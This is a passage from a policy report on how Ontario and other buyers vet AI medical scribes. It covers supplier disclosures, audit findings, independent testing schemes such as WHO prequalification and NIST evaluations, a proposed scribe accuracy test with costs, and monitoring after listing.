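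Suppliers were best at describing what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score for this. For training data, 22 forms got the lowest score. One supplier wrote that it had used "tens of thousands of images" without saying what the images showed. Performance results were missing from 21 forms. In 18 of those, the supplier mentioned a measure, such as accuracy or word error rate, but gave no number.

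The remaining forms did contain figures, but none came from a publicly available dataset. One supplier reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Suppose the product is a chatbot that answers residents' questions for a city. A buyer would need to know several more things before relying on the figure:

- **How many questions the supplier asked.** Eighteen right answers out of 20 make 90 percent, but the true rate could then be anywhere from 68 to 99 percent. With 1,800 out of 2,000, it would be between about 89 and 91 percent.
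- **Where the questions came from.** The people who built the chatbot may have written questions that they knew it could answer.
- **Who judged the answers.** The supplier's staff might count a half-right answer as correct.
- **Which answers were wrong.** If a tenth of the questions were about housing benefits, a chatbot that got all of those wrong and everything else right would also score 90 percent.
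- **Which version the supplier tested.** A new underlying model may behave differently.

If every supplier used the same public dataset, buyers could compare the scores. But suppliers could tune their products to a public dataset, so a high score on it would be weaker evidence than the same score on questions the suppliers had never seen.

When asked about performance, some suppliers reported business benefits instead. One reported a 70 to 90 percent cut in report-writing time, the same range that Ontario's family doctors gave for paperwork with AI scribes. Buyers reasonably want to know how much time a tool saves, but that figure doesn't measure the quality of the reports.

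The sample is small and made up of companies that chose to take part, which are probably more open than the average supplier. But the forms were voluntary and many were public, so a supplier bidding for a contract might disclose more.

### Why suppliers say so little

Suppliers told Kuehnert and colleagues that they assume anything they send to a government may become public under freedom of information law and reach a competitor. One described its methods as "our edge". Smaller firms without lawyers were especially cautious. Many suppliers also build on models from larger developers and can't say what data those models were trained on, because the developers don't tell them.

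Suppliers also saw the form as advertising. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product, and some buyers encouraged this. A finance specialist at one city cared only whether the AI solved the problem, not how it worked.

These reasons explain some gaps better than others. A company that builds on someone else's model may be unable to describe the training data, but it can still test its own product. Any company can publish an error rate without revealing its methods. A supplier with poor results has a reason to withhold them, and one with good results gains little by publishing them when its rivals can attract the same customers by writing "high accuracy". More questions on the form would not change this, because a supplier loses nothing by leaving out its results.

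Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the forms work better as the start of a conversation than as evidence of quality. One supplier wrote that it manages bias through mandatory human review, and an agency could follow up by asking who the reviewers are and what they look for. A city privacy specialist described a supplier that gave frank, imperfect answers because it trusted the agency not to use those answers against it. The researchers advise the coalition not to base a quality certification on the forms alone, and suggest that agencies combine them with independent audits, pilots or tests.

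This is good advice for a city with an IT department, but a three-doctor clinic would need the agency running the list to have the conversation on its behalf. The supplier was candid because little depended on its answers, and it would probably have been more guarded if those answers had determined whether it got onto a list.

### The missing documents in Ontario

Ontario's bidders had more reason to disclose information than the companies that filled in FactSheets, because security documents earned points. The request for bids called for internal policies and external audit reports, or a timeline for providing them. All 20 approved suppliers declared that they maintained the necessary documents, but according to the Auditor General of Ontario, 11 sent no third-party security report or certificate, and five sent no threat or privacy assessments.

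Supply Ontario's public page on the scribe list gives a different impression. Supply Ontario says suppliers "were required to provide at least one industry-recognized certification" and that it accepted three: a SOC 2 Type 2 report from the past 12 months, ISO 27001, or HITRUST r2, a security certification common in American health care. The timeline probably explains the difference, since a supplier could meet the terms of the request for bids by promising to provide a certificate by a certain date. The page doesn't mention this option, so a doctor reading it would assume that every listed company had already provided one.

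There was a good reason to allow a timeline, because a SOC 2 Type 2 report covers several months of operation and a young company can't produce one on demand. A strict rule would have favoured large firms. But Supply Ontario could have waited to approve these suppliers until their documents arrived. The Auditor General did not report how many of them sent the documents they had promised, and some may have done so since.

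Evaluators checked whether suppliers had submitted their SOC 2 reports on time and whether the auditors had noted exceptions, meaning controls that had not worked properly. They did not check whether the reports covered the controls needed for AI. Fifteen of the 20 suppliers sent threat and privacy assessments, and the average score for these across all 20 was 3 out of 10. If the five that sent nothing scored zero, the others averaged about 4, which suggests that many of the assessments were weak.

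Doctors choosing a scribe instead see a comparison chart, Supply Ontario's *Vendor Feature Matrix Tender 20123 V2*, dated 25 June 2026. It marks each of 29 products with a tick or a blank for each feature. The table below compares these ticks and the statement about certificates with what the Auditor General found in the original 20 bids.

| Subject | What Supply Ontario tells buyers | What the first 20 suppliers gave evaluators |
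|---|---|---|
| Security certificate | Suppliers had to provide at least one | 11 provided none |
| Threat and privacy assessments | All 29 products ticked for regular assessments by independent professionals | Five provided none |
| Accents | All 29 ticked for transcribing accents accurately | Descriptions of how they control bias, with no test results required |
| Complete notes | All 29 ticked for capturing full information from the visit | Test notes, in which 17 suppliers' scribes left out key mental health details |
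| Location of data | All 29 ticked for keeping data in Canada, or telling users and meeting equal security standards | Their own confirmation that data stays in Canada, without evidence |

The ticks are more recent than the bids, so some may reflect real improvements. But an earlier chart, Supply Ontario's *Vendor Feature Matrix Tender 20123 V1*, had the same unbroken rows of ticks in December 2025, a month after the audit's fieldwork ended. It covered 18 of the original 20 products, so at least three products with a tick for independent assessments came from suppliers that had sent none with their bids.

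The ticks probably record what suppliers must do, or say they do, rather than what anyone has checked. The text beside the tick for assessments reads that vendors "must regularly conduct" them. All 29 products have a tick in each of the ten rows on privacy and security, so the chart can't help a doctor choose the more secure one. Blanks appear only in rows on features, languages and links to medical records. All 29 products have a tick for multi-factor authentication, but seven have a blank for two-factor authentication further down, perhaps because the second row concerns only logging in through the medical record. The chart has no row for certificates or error rates.

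Supply Ontario publishes a short profile of each product on the same website, and these profiles read like advertising. The profile of Mikata Health's scribe describes it as "one of the most accurate AI scribes available" but gives no figure to support the claim. Several companies say how many hours their product saves a doctor, but none gives an error rate.

### ADGScribe's testimonials

A supplier's account of itself may be very unreliable. ADGScribe's website carried testimonials under the names Dr. David Mehta and Dr. James Wellington, neither of whom appears on any Canadian register of doctors. Both testimonials said the product had saved hours of paperwork. Giancola and Vescera, working for the Investigative Journalism Foundation and the broadcaster TVO, found the two headshots on other websites, with different names and occupations.

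The reused photographs make an honest explanation hard to find, and the company offered none, though the reviewers could in theory be retired, or practise abroad, since the parent company, ADGTech, is also registered in India.

The reporters also linked ADGTech to Surrey Speak, a news website in British Columbia that publishes what appear to be AI-generated articles. In February, the site reported that a Vancouver politician, William Azaroff, had resigned in disgrace from a party post he had never held. An ADGTech spokesperson denied any connection with the site, but one of the company's directors told the foundation that ADGTech's chief executive "looks after" the site.

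None of this shows that ADGScribe makes more mistakes than other scribes. The article doesn't say when the testimonials were posted, so they may not have been online when Supply Ontario assessed the bid. But a supplier's declaration is only as reliable as the company that signs it. The reporters used public registers and an image search, and an agency could run the same checks on 20 companies in a few days.

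The Investigative Journalism Foundation published the findings on 8 June 2026 in Vescera's *Medical transcription tool approved by Ontario linked to AI-generated news website* (2026). Supply Ontario did not respond to the reporters' questions. Seventeen days after the article appeared, it issued its new comparison chart with ADGScribe in the first column, and the product was still on the list in late July.

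Suppliers can also use the listing itself as evidence. *Best AI clinical workflow platform in Canada (2026)*, a blog post by Empathia AI, another listed company, tells clinicians that whether procurement bodies have formally vetted a supplier is now "a concrete, checkable fact". Clinicians can check that the company is on the list, but much of the vetting consisted of accepting suppliers' statements.

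### What certificates leave out

Nine of the 20 suppliers sent a security report or certificate. With certificates from the other 11, evaluators would have known much more about how the companies protect data, but almost nothing more about how accurate the scribes' notes were. They found errors in the notes from every supplier's scribe, including those from the nine that sent documents. Two recordings are too few to show whether certified companies do better on average.

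The supplier of Heidi, an AI scribe now on Ontario's list, reports an ISO 27001 certificate, a SOC 2 Type 2 report covering security, availability and confidentiality, and a certificate for ISO 9001, a general quality management standard. These give a hospital reasonable assurance that the company runs its systems carefully and has a process for fixing problems. But a company could hold all three even if its scribe named the wrong drug in one of every 50 notes.

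Kuehnert and colleagues found in interviews that agencies often use such certificates as a rough guide to whether a supplier is competent. The researchers note that nothing comparable exists for a model's behaviour, bias or suitability for a particular use.

ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI, comes closest. The current edition was published in December 2023, and certification bodies audit companies against it much as they do for ISO 27001. In 2025, ISO added ISO 42006, which sets requirements for those bodies. To be certified, a company must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, set objectives, and monitor how the systems perform. An auditor would therefore ask a company that sells an AI scribe how it tests the scribe's notes, a question a security auditor has no reason to ask.

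ISO 42001 does not set a maximum error rate. Each company decides what level of performance is acceptable, and the auditor checks that it has a sound process for deciding and follows it, so two certified companies could set very different limits. The standard is voluntary, and Supply Ontario did not accept it as one of the certificates for its scribe list. One listed supplier, Zokforce, advertises "SOC 2 readiness, ISO 42001 alignment" in its profile. These are the company's own descriptions, and neither means that an outside auditor has issued a report or certificate.

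### Recommendations 7 and 8

In her seventh recommendation, on the missing security documents, Spence asked Supply Ontario to obtain third-party reports from every scribe supplier each year, to require a SOC 2 Type 2 report or a security assessment with every future software bid, and to have evaluators check that the reports cover the expected controls.

Supply Ontario agreed, and said that all current scribe contracts now require a SOC 2 Type 2 report every year. This is its most useful commitment on scribes because, unlike the promise of minimum scores, it applies to companies already on the list. For new purchases, Spence had asked it to "always" require a report with the bid, but it promised only to "assess" making reports mandatory "where feasible". A future competition could therefore still approve a supplier that had only promised to send a report.

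Raza and Spithoff, the family doctors who criticised the process in Healthy Debate, consider independent verification the audit's most important recommendation. They are right that suppliers' own claims are not enough, but annual SOC 2 reports would verify only part of what doctors need to know.

Spence's eighth recommendation was that Supply Ontario either require bias test results from suppliers or test the products for bias itself before choosing. Supply Ontario took the first option, but only for future AI purchases. Suppliers of the 29 products already listed don't have to provide anything new.

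Supply Ontario's choice leaves the testing with suppliers. If it doesn't specify the recordings, the groups of speakers and what counts as an error, each supplier will decide for itself. A supplier that tested five recordings of accented speech could truthfully report that it had found no difference between groups, and evaluators would have another claim like "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". To get comparable results, evaluators would have to give every bidder the same recordings and score the notes by the same rules, which is most of the work of Spence's second option.

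## Independent testing as a condition of listing

Supply Ontario has left bias testing to suppliers, but public buyers of malaria tests and bulletproof vests have required independent testing for years. Their schemes show who can run such tests, who can pay for them, and how a product that passes can still work badly for its users.

### Diagnostic tests and medicines

The World Health Organization (WHO) prequalifies vaccines, medicines and diagnostic tests for UN agencies and international funds, which buy them largely for poorer countries. The programme began with vaccines in 1987. By 2025 nearly 1,750 products were prequalified or had an emergency listing, according to WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026).

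Diagnostic tests are the closest parallel to AI scribes, because both can give a plausible answer that is wrong. To have WHO list its malaria test, a company submits a dossier of evidence and the test's labelling, and opens its factory to inspectors. The test must also pass a laboratory evaluation, as must many other types of test, including those for HIV. WHO (2025) made that evaluation a separate requirement from 1 January 2026.

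According to WHO's *Performance Evaluation*, WHO writes the test protocol with international experts, and only laboratories that it has audited may carry it out. The manufacturer either hires one of these laboratories, with WHO's approval, or lets WHO choose. The manufacturer then sends in kits from at least two production lots. The laboratory measures how many infected samples the test detects and how many uninfected ones it reports as negative. It also checks whether the lots differ and whether a clinic with little equipment could use the kit.

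The laboratory must send its results directly to WHO and may not share them with the manufacturer. The manufacturer gets 30 days to comment on WHO's draft report. WHO then compares the results with pass criteria it set in advance in the protocol. It publishes a summary for each product that passes, and may also publish failures.

The manufacturer pays for the testing, and WHO adds 13 percent if it has to choose the laboratory and coordinate the work. WHO also charges US$17,000 for a full assessment of the dossier, factory and labelling, US$3,000 to assess some later changes and US$4,000 a year to stay on the list (WHO, 2025). A manufacturer can pay for a test without controlling it, because WHO owns the results and writes the report. The arrangement is weaker when the manufacturer picks the laboratory, since a laboratory that wants repeat business has some reason to be lenient.

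According to WHO's *Prequalification Procedures and Fees*, a listing lasts as long as the manufacturer reports every year, declares changes to the product and allows further inspections.

For medicines, WHO relies more on paperwork. According to WHO's *Assessment*, two assessors examine the evidence on a drug's quality and two more examine its safety and efficacy, with one in each pair reviewing the other's work. Inspectors visit the factory and, if necessary, the clinical study sites. The manufacturer must resubmit its evidence every five years.

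WHO cites outside assessments from 2019 and 2023 that estimated prequalification saves US$30 to US$40 for every dollar spent on it. The estimates cover the whole programme, so they can't show how much of the saving comes from the laboratory tests.

### How products passed and still failed

In 2004, WHO removed two HIV medicines made by the Indian company Cipla from its list. Cipla had hired contract laboratories to show that its copies worked like the original drugs, and inspectors found that the laboratories did not meet international standards. WHO later reinstated both medicines, according to aidsmap's *Two Cipla antiretrovirals return to WHO prequalification list*. WHO had checked the study results, but at that time it did not routinely inspect the laboratories that produced them, as Manufacturing Chemist's *WHO removes three more AIDS drugs from prequalified list* reported. Ontario would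 face the same risk if it accepted bias test results from firms that suppliers had hired.

A more recent case shows why WHO inspects factories as well as testing products. In October 2025 its inspectors visited Meril Diagnostics, an Indian manufacturer, and found critical failings in its quality management. In January 2026 WHO removed all four of the company's listed products (three malaria tests and an HIV test). Yet a WHO laboratory in the Philippines had examined 29 production lots of Meril's malaria tests over the previous year and found no failures, according to The Global Fund's *Quality Assurance Information Notice for Health Products* (2026). The Global Fund, which finances treatment for AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, had received no reports of harm to patients. The inspectors may have caught a problem before it reached the kits, or the laboratory may have missed it, but in either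 case neither check could replace the other.

In Myanmar, a listed malaria test sold by Abbott did badly in the field. Researchers found that it detected only 18 percent of infections with *Plasmodium falciparum*, the deadliest malaria parasite, and 44 percent of those with *Plasmodium vivax*, the University of Oxford reported. Other brands did much better. The test had WHO's approval, and health programmes across the region used it, according to Thein, Soe and colleagues in *The underperforming Abbott-Bioline Malaria Ag P.f/P.v rapid diagnostic test*. WHO had been reviewing complaints since August 2024 and issued a public notice about faint and false negative results in March 2025, a spokesperson said in *Malaria rapid diagnostic test not fit for purpose*. She added that complaints about other brands were rising too.

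The product may have changed after WHO approved it, or the samples WHO tested may have differed from those of patients in Myanmar. An AI scribe could fail for either reason, since its supplier can replace the underlying model overnight and its users may not speak like the people in the test recordings.

### Body armour

The US National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the research arm of the Justice Department, sets a standard for police body armour and publishes a list of models that meet it. The manufacturer pays an approved laboratory to shoot at samples mounted on clay. A model fails if a bullet goes through or dents the clay by more than 44 millimetres. Police departments have a strong reason to buy from the list, because a federal programme that pays up to half the cost of vests covers only models that meet the standard.

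In 2003 a bullet went through a police officer's vest in Forest Hills, Pennsylvania, although the model had passed the National Institute of Justice (NIJ) test. The vest contained Zylon, a strong synthetic fibre. NIJ then shot at 103 used Zylon vests, and bullets penetrated 60 of them. Heat and moisture weaken Zylon, but laboratories had tested only new vests. Since 2008 laboratories have also had to tumble samples in hot, humid air for ten days before shooting at them.

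NIJ also checks that manufacturers sell the same armour they sent to the laboratory. Each month its staff list models that nobody has inspected in the past ten months, and independent inspectors make surprise visits, according to Body Armor News' *Ballistic Body Armor*. The inspectors take vests from the production line for testing. Between September 2010 and September 2017, inspectors made 312 visits and took 898 models. They found 79 variations in construction, and NIJ removed 22 models from the list, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Follow-up Inspection and Testing Program Helps Stop Potential Armor Issues*.

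About one model in 11 therefore differed from what the laboratory had approved, even though manufacturers knew that inspectors might come. Many of the differences may have been harmless, since manufacturers resolved them and most models stayed on the list, but the original test could not have revealed them. The inspections also missed some models, because some manufacturers made a model for one contract and stopped before inspectors could take a sample. According to Police1, a police news site, NIJ responded by inspecting each new model as soon as production began.

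A test result also expires when the standard behind it is replaced. The National Institute of Justice (2014) announced that it would withdraw its lists of armour that met superseded versions. Buyers can add their own safeguards. A tender on BidNet Direct, a procurement website, required suppliers to build listed armour "identically to the original model tested". A buyer of AI scribes could similarly require suppliers to provide the software version that was tested.

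### Face recognition

Governments have independently tested one kind of AI, face recognition, for more than 20 years. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a continuing evaluation, and developers anywhere in the world can send it their software for free. NIST runs the software on its own computers, using millions of photographs that developers can't see, including mugshots, visa photos and border photos. It publishes each developer's error rates by name. It also limits how often each developer may submit, to stop them from using the test to tune their products.

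NIST reports how often the software misses a true match when the rate of false matches is held at a fixed level, such as one in a million. It sets no pass mark and approves no vendors, so the buyer decides what is good enough.

Under a 2022 Virginia law, the state's purchasing division may not approve a face recognition system for local police unless NIST has evaluated it. The algorithm must have found at least 98 percent of true matches on a relevant set of photographs, with minimal variation by race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender. Approved suppliers must provide new NIST results every year.

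The 98 percent minimum for finding true matches is weaker than it looks because the law sets no limit on false matches. A system could meet it by accepting almost any resemblance, which would also produce many false matches. A scribe test that counted only omissions would have the same flaw, since a scribe that pads its notes with guesses would omit very little.

NIST's public results also showed differences in error rates between demographic groups, which developers had little reason to advertise. In December 2019, NIST reported results for 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers. Many wrongly matched people in some demographic groups 10 to 100 times as often as people in others, but some showed much smaller differences, so buyers could compare products on fairness.

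However, software that does well in laboratory tests can still fail or be misused in practice. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, who was innocent, after a face recognition search on a poor image from a shop's security video. NIST had tested algorithms from both companies whose software the system used. Accuracy on well-lit mugshots is a poor guide to accuracy on blurred video stills, and no test could have made the police treat the match as a lead instead of an identification.

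### Software that reads chest X-rays

Tuberculosis programmes use AI to read chest X-rays and pick out people who need a laboratory test. Independent researchers have tested these products side by side, and their method would suit scribes well. In 2021 Zhi Zhen Qin of the Stop TB Partnership, a UN-hosted organisation, and colleagues published a comparison of five commercial products. They ran each one on X-rays from 23,954 people at screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, and checked the results against a molecular test for tuberculosis that everyone had taken.

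Under the target WHO had already published for this task, a tool should find at least 90 percent of people with tuberculosis and correctly clear at least 70 percent of those without it. All five products did better than the local radiologists, but when the researchers set each one to find 90 percent of cases, only two cleared enough people without tuberculosis to meet the target. The products also did worse on older people and on those who had had tuberculosis before. WHO drew on independent evaluations when it recommended this kind of software in 2021 as an alternative to human readers for people aged 15 and over.

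The results apply only to the versions the researchers tested. Each product gives an X-ray a score, and the clinic chooses the cut-off above which it sends a patient for further tests. Qin and colleagues later compared old and new versions of the same products and found that a clinic would need a different cut-off after an update to find the same share of cases. A clinic that kept its old cut-off could miss more patients even though the new version was better.

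### Government AI institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, have expert staff and access to leading models that could help them test scribes, but they mostly test general-purpose models for dangerous capabilities and security weaknesses. In September 2025, for example, the US centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that they lagged behind American models in performance and security. Such an evaluation could help a hospital decide which underlying model to avoid, but it would not show whether a scribe built on a better model records the right dose.

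Other government bodies have moved closer to what buyers need. In August 2025 GSA, the US government's purchasing agency, opened a platform called USAi, where federal agencies can try models from several companies. That year, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, which a government agency set up, also paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms to test applications in real settings. Neither makes passing an independent test a condition of listing.

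US federal rules ask agencies to do much of this testing themselves. The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-22 directs them to test AI before buying it where practicable. According to TAIRC's *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement*, agencies should base continuing independent evaluation on data that resemble real use and that the supplier can't see. The principle is sound, but a small agency may lack the staff or data to apply it. TAIRC suggests that such agencies share evaluation facilities.

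The table sets out how the schemes work.

| Scheme | Who designs the test | Who pays | What passes | How long a result lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO, diagnostic tests | WHO and international experts | The manufacturer | Criteria that WHO sets in advance | While the manufacturer reports, declares changes and passes re-inspection |
| WHO, medicines | Manufacturers run studies to WHO's standards | Manufacturers and donors | Assessors accept the evidence and inspectors the sites | Five years, then reassessment |
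| NIJ, body armour | NIJ | The manufacturer pays for the first test | No bullet goes through, and the dent is 44 mm or less | Until a failed follow-up or a new standard |
| NIST, face recognition | NIST | The US government | NIST sets no mark; Virginia requires 98% of true matches | One version; Virginia wants new results yearly |
| Tuberculosis software | Independent researchers | Research funders | WHO's target of 90% of cases found and 70% of healthy people cleared | One version |

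### A test for AI scribes

Ontario could combine the best features of these schemes. The agency that runs the list, or a university working for it, would write the test and own the results, as WHO does. It would test every scribe with the same recordings and reviewers, as was done for the X-ray products. The tester would take out an ordinary subscription in the name of an ordinary clinic, so that the supplier could not prepare a special version. NIJ's inspectors take vests from the production line for the same reason.

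#### Hidden recordings

NIST can reuse its photographs for years because it runs developers' software on its own computers. An AI scribe usually works over the internet, so testing it sends the recordings to the supplier's servers. The supplier could keep them, even if its contract prohibited this. A scribe tester should therefore assume that the supplier has every recording after one use, and make a new set for each round.

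Testing all the products within the same few weeks would help, because the tester could then use one test set for all of them. A supplier that applied later would wait for the next round. To check that a new test set was no harder than the last, the tester could run the same open-weight model on both, since it can download such a model and keep it unchanged.

The recordings should sound like real consultations. The tester could ask clinicians to hold unscripted visits with actors, since Fox and colleagues found many more errors in such recordings than in their own written scenarios. It could pick the drugs and illnesses at random from the province's prescribing and billing data. Some visits should include interruptions, background noise and a patient who corrects an earlier answer.

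#### Graded errors and a minimum score

Before the round opens, the agency would publish a scale with examples. Three grades would probably be enough:

- A dangerous error could lead directly to serious harm. Examples are a wrong drug or dose, a missing allergy, an omitted mention of suicidal thoughts, and an examination that never took place.
- A significant error could change a patient's care but would probably come to light first, such as a missing follow-up appointment.
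- A minor error would not affect care, such as a misspelt street name.

Two clinicians would separately mark each note against a list of facts that a correct note must contain, without knowing which product wrote it. A third would settle disagreements.

The agency could keep the earlier example's pass mark of no more than three wrong-drug notes in 300 and add a limit of eight notes with any dangerous error. A buyer could then be 95 percent confident that a scribe that passed makes dangerous errors in fewer than 5 percent of its notes. A scribe with a true rate of 1.5 percent would stay within the limit of eight about 96 percent of the time. A scribe with a rate of 5.3 percent, the rate of serious errors that doctors found at Davis, would almost always fail.

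Even 5 percent is a lenient limit, and nobody yet knows how many of the 29 products on Ontario's list would meet it. The agency could run the first round as a trial, publish the results and then set the limit for the second round. It should not loosen the limit just to keep most suppliers on the list, because that would bring back the problem with Ontario's total pass mark.

#### Results by accent and language

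A set of 300 recordings could include 60 from each of five groups. In Ontario these might be English speakers with local accents, French speakers, speakers with each of two other common accents, and patients who use an interpreter. Sixty recordings per group are too few to measure small differences between groups, but enough to catch a serious failure.

Suppose any group with more than three notes containing dangerous errors got a larger test. A scribe that made such errors in 1 percent of notes would almost never trigger the larger test. One that made them in 10 percent of notes for French speakers would trigger it about 86 percent of the time.

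A scribe that passed overall but failed for French speakers could stay on the list for English only. WHO similarly distinguishes between types of specimen. If a manufacturer claims its kit works on several types, and performance differs between them, the laboratory evaluates one type in full and checks the others separately.

#### Publication and sharing

The agency would publish the number of errors of each grade for every product, including those that failed, with the results for each group, the version and the date. Supply Ontario's comparison chart could show these numbers instead of its unbroken rows of ticks. Suppliers could have 30 days to comment on a draft, as manufacturers do at WHO.

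Other provinces, Canada Health Infoway and individual hospitals could use the same results. Medicines regulators already share work in this way. In November 2025 Zambia's regulator approved the HIV prevention drug lenacapavir in 12 working days by drawing on assessments by other trusted authorities, and Zimbabwe's took 18. American cities have shown that public bodies will also cooperate on buying AI. More than 600 public-sector organisations now belong to the coalition behind the AI FactSheet, according to Kuehnert and colleagues.

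Sharing would also spread mistakes. If the recordings contained no patients from northern Ontario, every buyer that relied on the results would be unprepared for those patients. The agency should therefore publish its methods in detail, and its recordings once it retires them, so that others can criticise the test.

### What it would cost

The estimate below covers one yearly round for 29 products. It assumes that clinicians cost C$200 an hour and that each recording requires an hour and a half of their time, including writing the list of correct facts, and C$120 for an actor and a technician. It also assumes that two clinicians spend ten minutes each on every note, and that a third spends 20 hours per product settling disagreements.

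| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| New recordings | 300 at C$420 each | C$126,000 |
| Marking the notes | 120 hours of clinicians' time per product | C$696,000 |
| Subscriptions, playing the recordings and collecting the notes | C$2,000 per product | C$58,000 |
| Permanent staff | Three people at C$150,000 each | C$450,000 |
| Total | | C$1,330,000 |

This comes to about C$46,000 per product. If 5,000 Ontario doctors use scribes, as the health minister's spokesperson said, it is C$266 per doctor a year, or about C$22 a month. The hourly rate affects the total most. If clinicians cost C$400 an hour, the total would rise to about C$2.1 million.

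Marking takes up more than half of the budget. The agency could reduce this cost by using AI reviewers to check for everything except omissions, and by stopping as soon as a product exceeds a limit. For example, it could stop marking a scribe that had nine dangerous notes among its first 100.

### Objections

Independent testing takes time. The median diagnostic test that WHO prequalified in 2025 took 468 days from start to finish, and the median medicine took 473. WHO's own median share of that time was 95 days for diagnostics and 175 for medicines, so much of the wait was not due to WHO. It prequalified the first lenacapavir products in 36 days by relying on another regulator's assessment.

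Testing an AI scribe requires no factory inspection. Forty clinicians working one day a week could do all 3,480 hours of marking in about 12 weeks, and the comment period would bring the round to about four months. A supplier that just missed a yearly round would wait much longer, so a second round each year may be worth the extra cost. Meanwhile, the agency could list new products provisionally if it labelled them "not yet tested" wherever doctors see the list. WHO has a similar route for emergencies, and in 2025 it moved two Covid-19 tests from emergency listing to full prequalification.

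The cost to small firms is a more serious problem. When WHO began charging manufacturers of medicines, public health advocates feared that the fees would reduce access (New 2013, *WHO Now Charging Fees For Drug Prequalification, Raising Access Fears*). Three years later, WHO agreed with industry and other partners on new fees worth US$20 million a year (Brennan 2016, *WHO to Add $20m in Industry Fees to Keep Prequalification Program Sustainable*). It is still unclear whether the fees have harmed access, according to Rethink Priorities' *An overview of WHO prequalification*, which estimates that they cover about 30 percent of the programme's budget.

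If each scribe supplier paid C$46,000, a company with 20 clinics would pay C$2,300 per clinic and one with 1,000 clinics would pay C$46. The agency could avoid this disparity by paying for the test itself and recovering the money through a small charge on each subscription, so that every supplier paid in proportion to its sales. Suppliers would also not be hiring the testers, so the testers would have no need to please them.

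Suppliers will certainly tune their products to the test. This is harmless, even useful, when the test resembles the work, because a company that tries to get drug names right in 300 varied consultations will probably get them right elsewhere. It becomes a problem when suppliers can predict the material. Fresh recordings, randomly chosen drugs and ordinary subscriptions make the material much harder to predict, and a limit of one attempt per round would stop a company from resubmitting until it passed by luck.

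Qualified testers are scarce in some fields. NRL, an Australian laboratory, says it is one of 14 that WHO uses for evaluations and one of only two for bloodborne infections. WHO's prequalification department also lost 35 experienced staff in 2025. Scribe testing needs less specialised equipment, because most of the work is comparing a note with a conversation, which any experienced clinician can learn to do. People who can design the sample and interpret the results are scarcer, but one small team could do that for the whole country.

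Independent evaluators may be harder to find than skilled ones. OntarioMD supplied some of the evaluators for the province's list, but it also promoted the list to doctors, so it would be poorly placed to judge whether listed products work. A university department that receives no money from scribe suppliers would be a better choice.

Some buyers may prefer to rely on benchmarks, the standard tests AI developers use to compare models. Benchmarks are cheap and public, but few resemble a consultation in a noisy clinic. A model can score highly on medical exam questions and still write down an examination that never happened, because those questions don't test whether it leaves a section blank when it should. TAIRC also warns that independence removes only one conflict of interest and doesn't fix a badly designed test. An agency that hired an outside laboratory to run a general benchmark would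 get independent results from the wrong test, so the choice of recordings deserves at least as much attention as the choice of tester.

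## Monitoring, re-testing and removal after listing

Even a well-designed test covers only the version the agency tested. Ontario's scribe list runs until at least April 2028, and NHS England's registry runs until December 2028 or 2029. A supplier could rebuild most of its product several times in that period without changing the name on the list. Unless somebody keeps checking the product, the approval becomes a less reliable guide for doctors each year.

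### What changes behind the same name

An AI scribe typically uses a speech model to turn the recording into text, a language model to turn the text into a note, and written instructions that tell the language model what to include. The supplier can change any of these separately. Many suppliers rent their language model from a larger developer, which releases new versions every few months and eventually retires the old ones.

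A newer model usually writes better notes on average but may make mistakes that the old one didn't. Editing the scribe's instructions can matter just as much. For example, if doctors complain that notes leave out physical examinations, the supplier might add the line "always include an examination section". This would probably reduce omissions, but the scribe might start inventing examinations for telephone visits.

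Some products also vary from one doctor to the next. Ontario requires scribes to let clinicians customise their templates. According to Supply Ontario's published profiles, Vero learns how each clinician writes and SinaAI sells a "self-learning" version. Two doctors in the same clinic could therefore use the same listed product and get different notes from the same conversation.

The products are also taking on new tasks. Krista Balenko of Canada Health Infoway told the C.D. Howe Institute meeting that several suppliers were adding form completion, billing support and clinical "co-pilot" functions to their scribes. On Ontario's list, Heidi now brings up clinical guidelines during a consultation and can make phone calls, DocSplain offers second opinions and patient triage, and Scribeberry can take a patient's history by itself. Supply Ontario doesn't state which of these functions existed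 when evaluators scored the products. Its accuracy test covered only notes, so it provided no evidence about second opinions or phone calls.

Simon Kos, Heidi's chief medical officer, told Canadian Healthcare Network that as scribes take on such work, regulators would probably classify them as medical devices, and that Heidi would welcome this.

It can be hard to tell which product a listing covers. The profile for Data Centre Intelligence, one of the original 20 suppliers, describes a company that brings the Snowflake data platform to public bodies and doesn't mention a scribe.

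### What the lists require after approval

Ontario's main continuing requirements for listed AI scribes are a yearly SOC 2 Type 2 report and regular threat and privacy assessments, none of which tests the notes the scribes write. Supply Ontario also requires a scribe to warn the clinician if it fails to process part of a conversation, which would catch lost audio but not a wrong drug name. The Auditor General of Ontario mentions no duty to re-test notes or report errors after listing.

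She found a similar gap in the government's own AI projects. A steering committee endorses each project, but the ministry had not yet decided who would track projects afterwards, how or when. She calls threat assessments critical both before a system goes live and before any significant change to it. Ontario could check the accuracy of its AI scribes at the same two points.

NHS England requires suppliers to provide evidence of post-market surveillance, keep their documents current, and submit any updated videos for review by the hub that manages the registry. The notice says that further reviews "may be required" as products develop, but gives no timetable. It doesn't define which changes a supplier must declare, so suppliers might differ on whether to report a new language model.

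UK medical device rules that took effect in June 2025 add a duty to report serious incidents to the MHRA, normally within 15 days. But someone first has to notice the harm and trace it to the AI-drafted note, and errors that a clinician corrects before signing will mostly go unreported.

*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Healthwatch England had found these errors. The registry had opened seven months earlier, but the warning came from Healthwatch, which represents patients.

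NHS organisations are getting more help with checking products themselves. *New programme to support meaningful adoption of ambient voice technology* (Jary, 2026) announced a support scheme in October, and Health Innovation West Midlands says it includes groups in which NHS staff can compare experiences and resources for evaluating scribes. National Health Executive reports in *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing* that the government has also accepted a national commission's recommendations on healthcare AI, which include monitoring AI devices throughout their lives.

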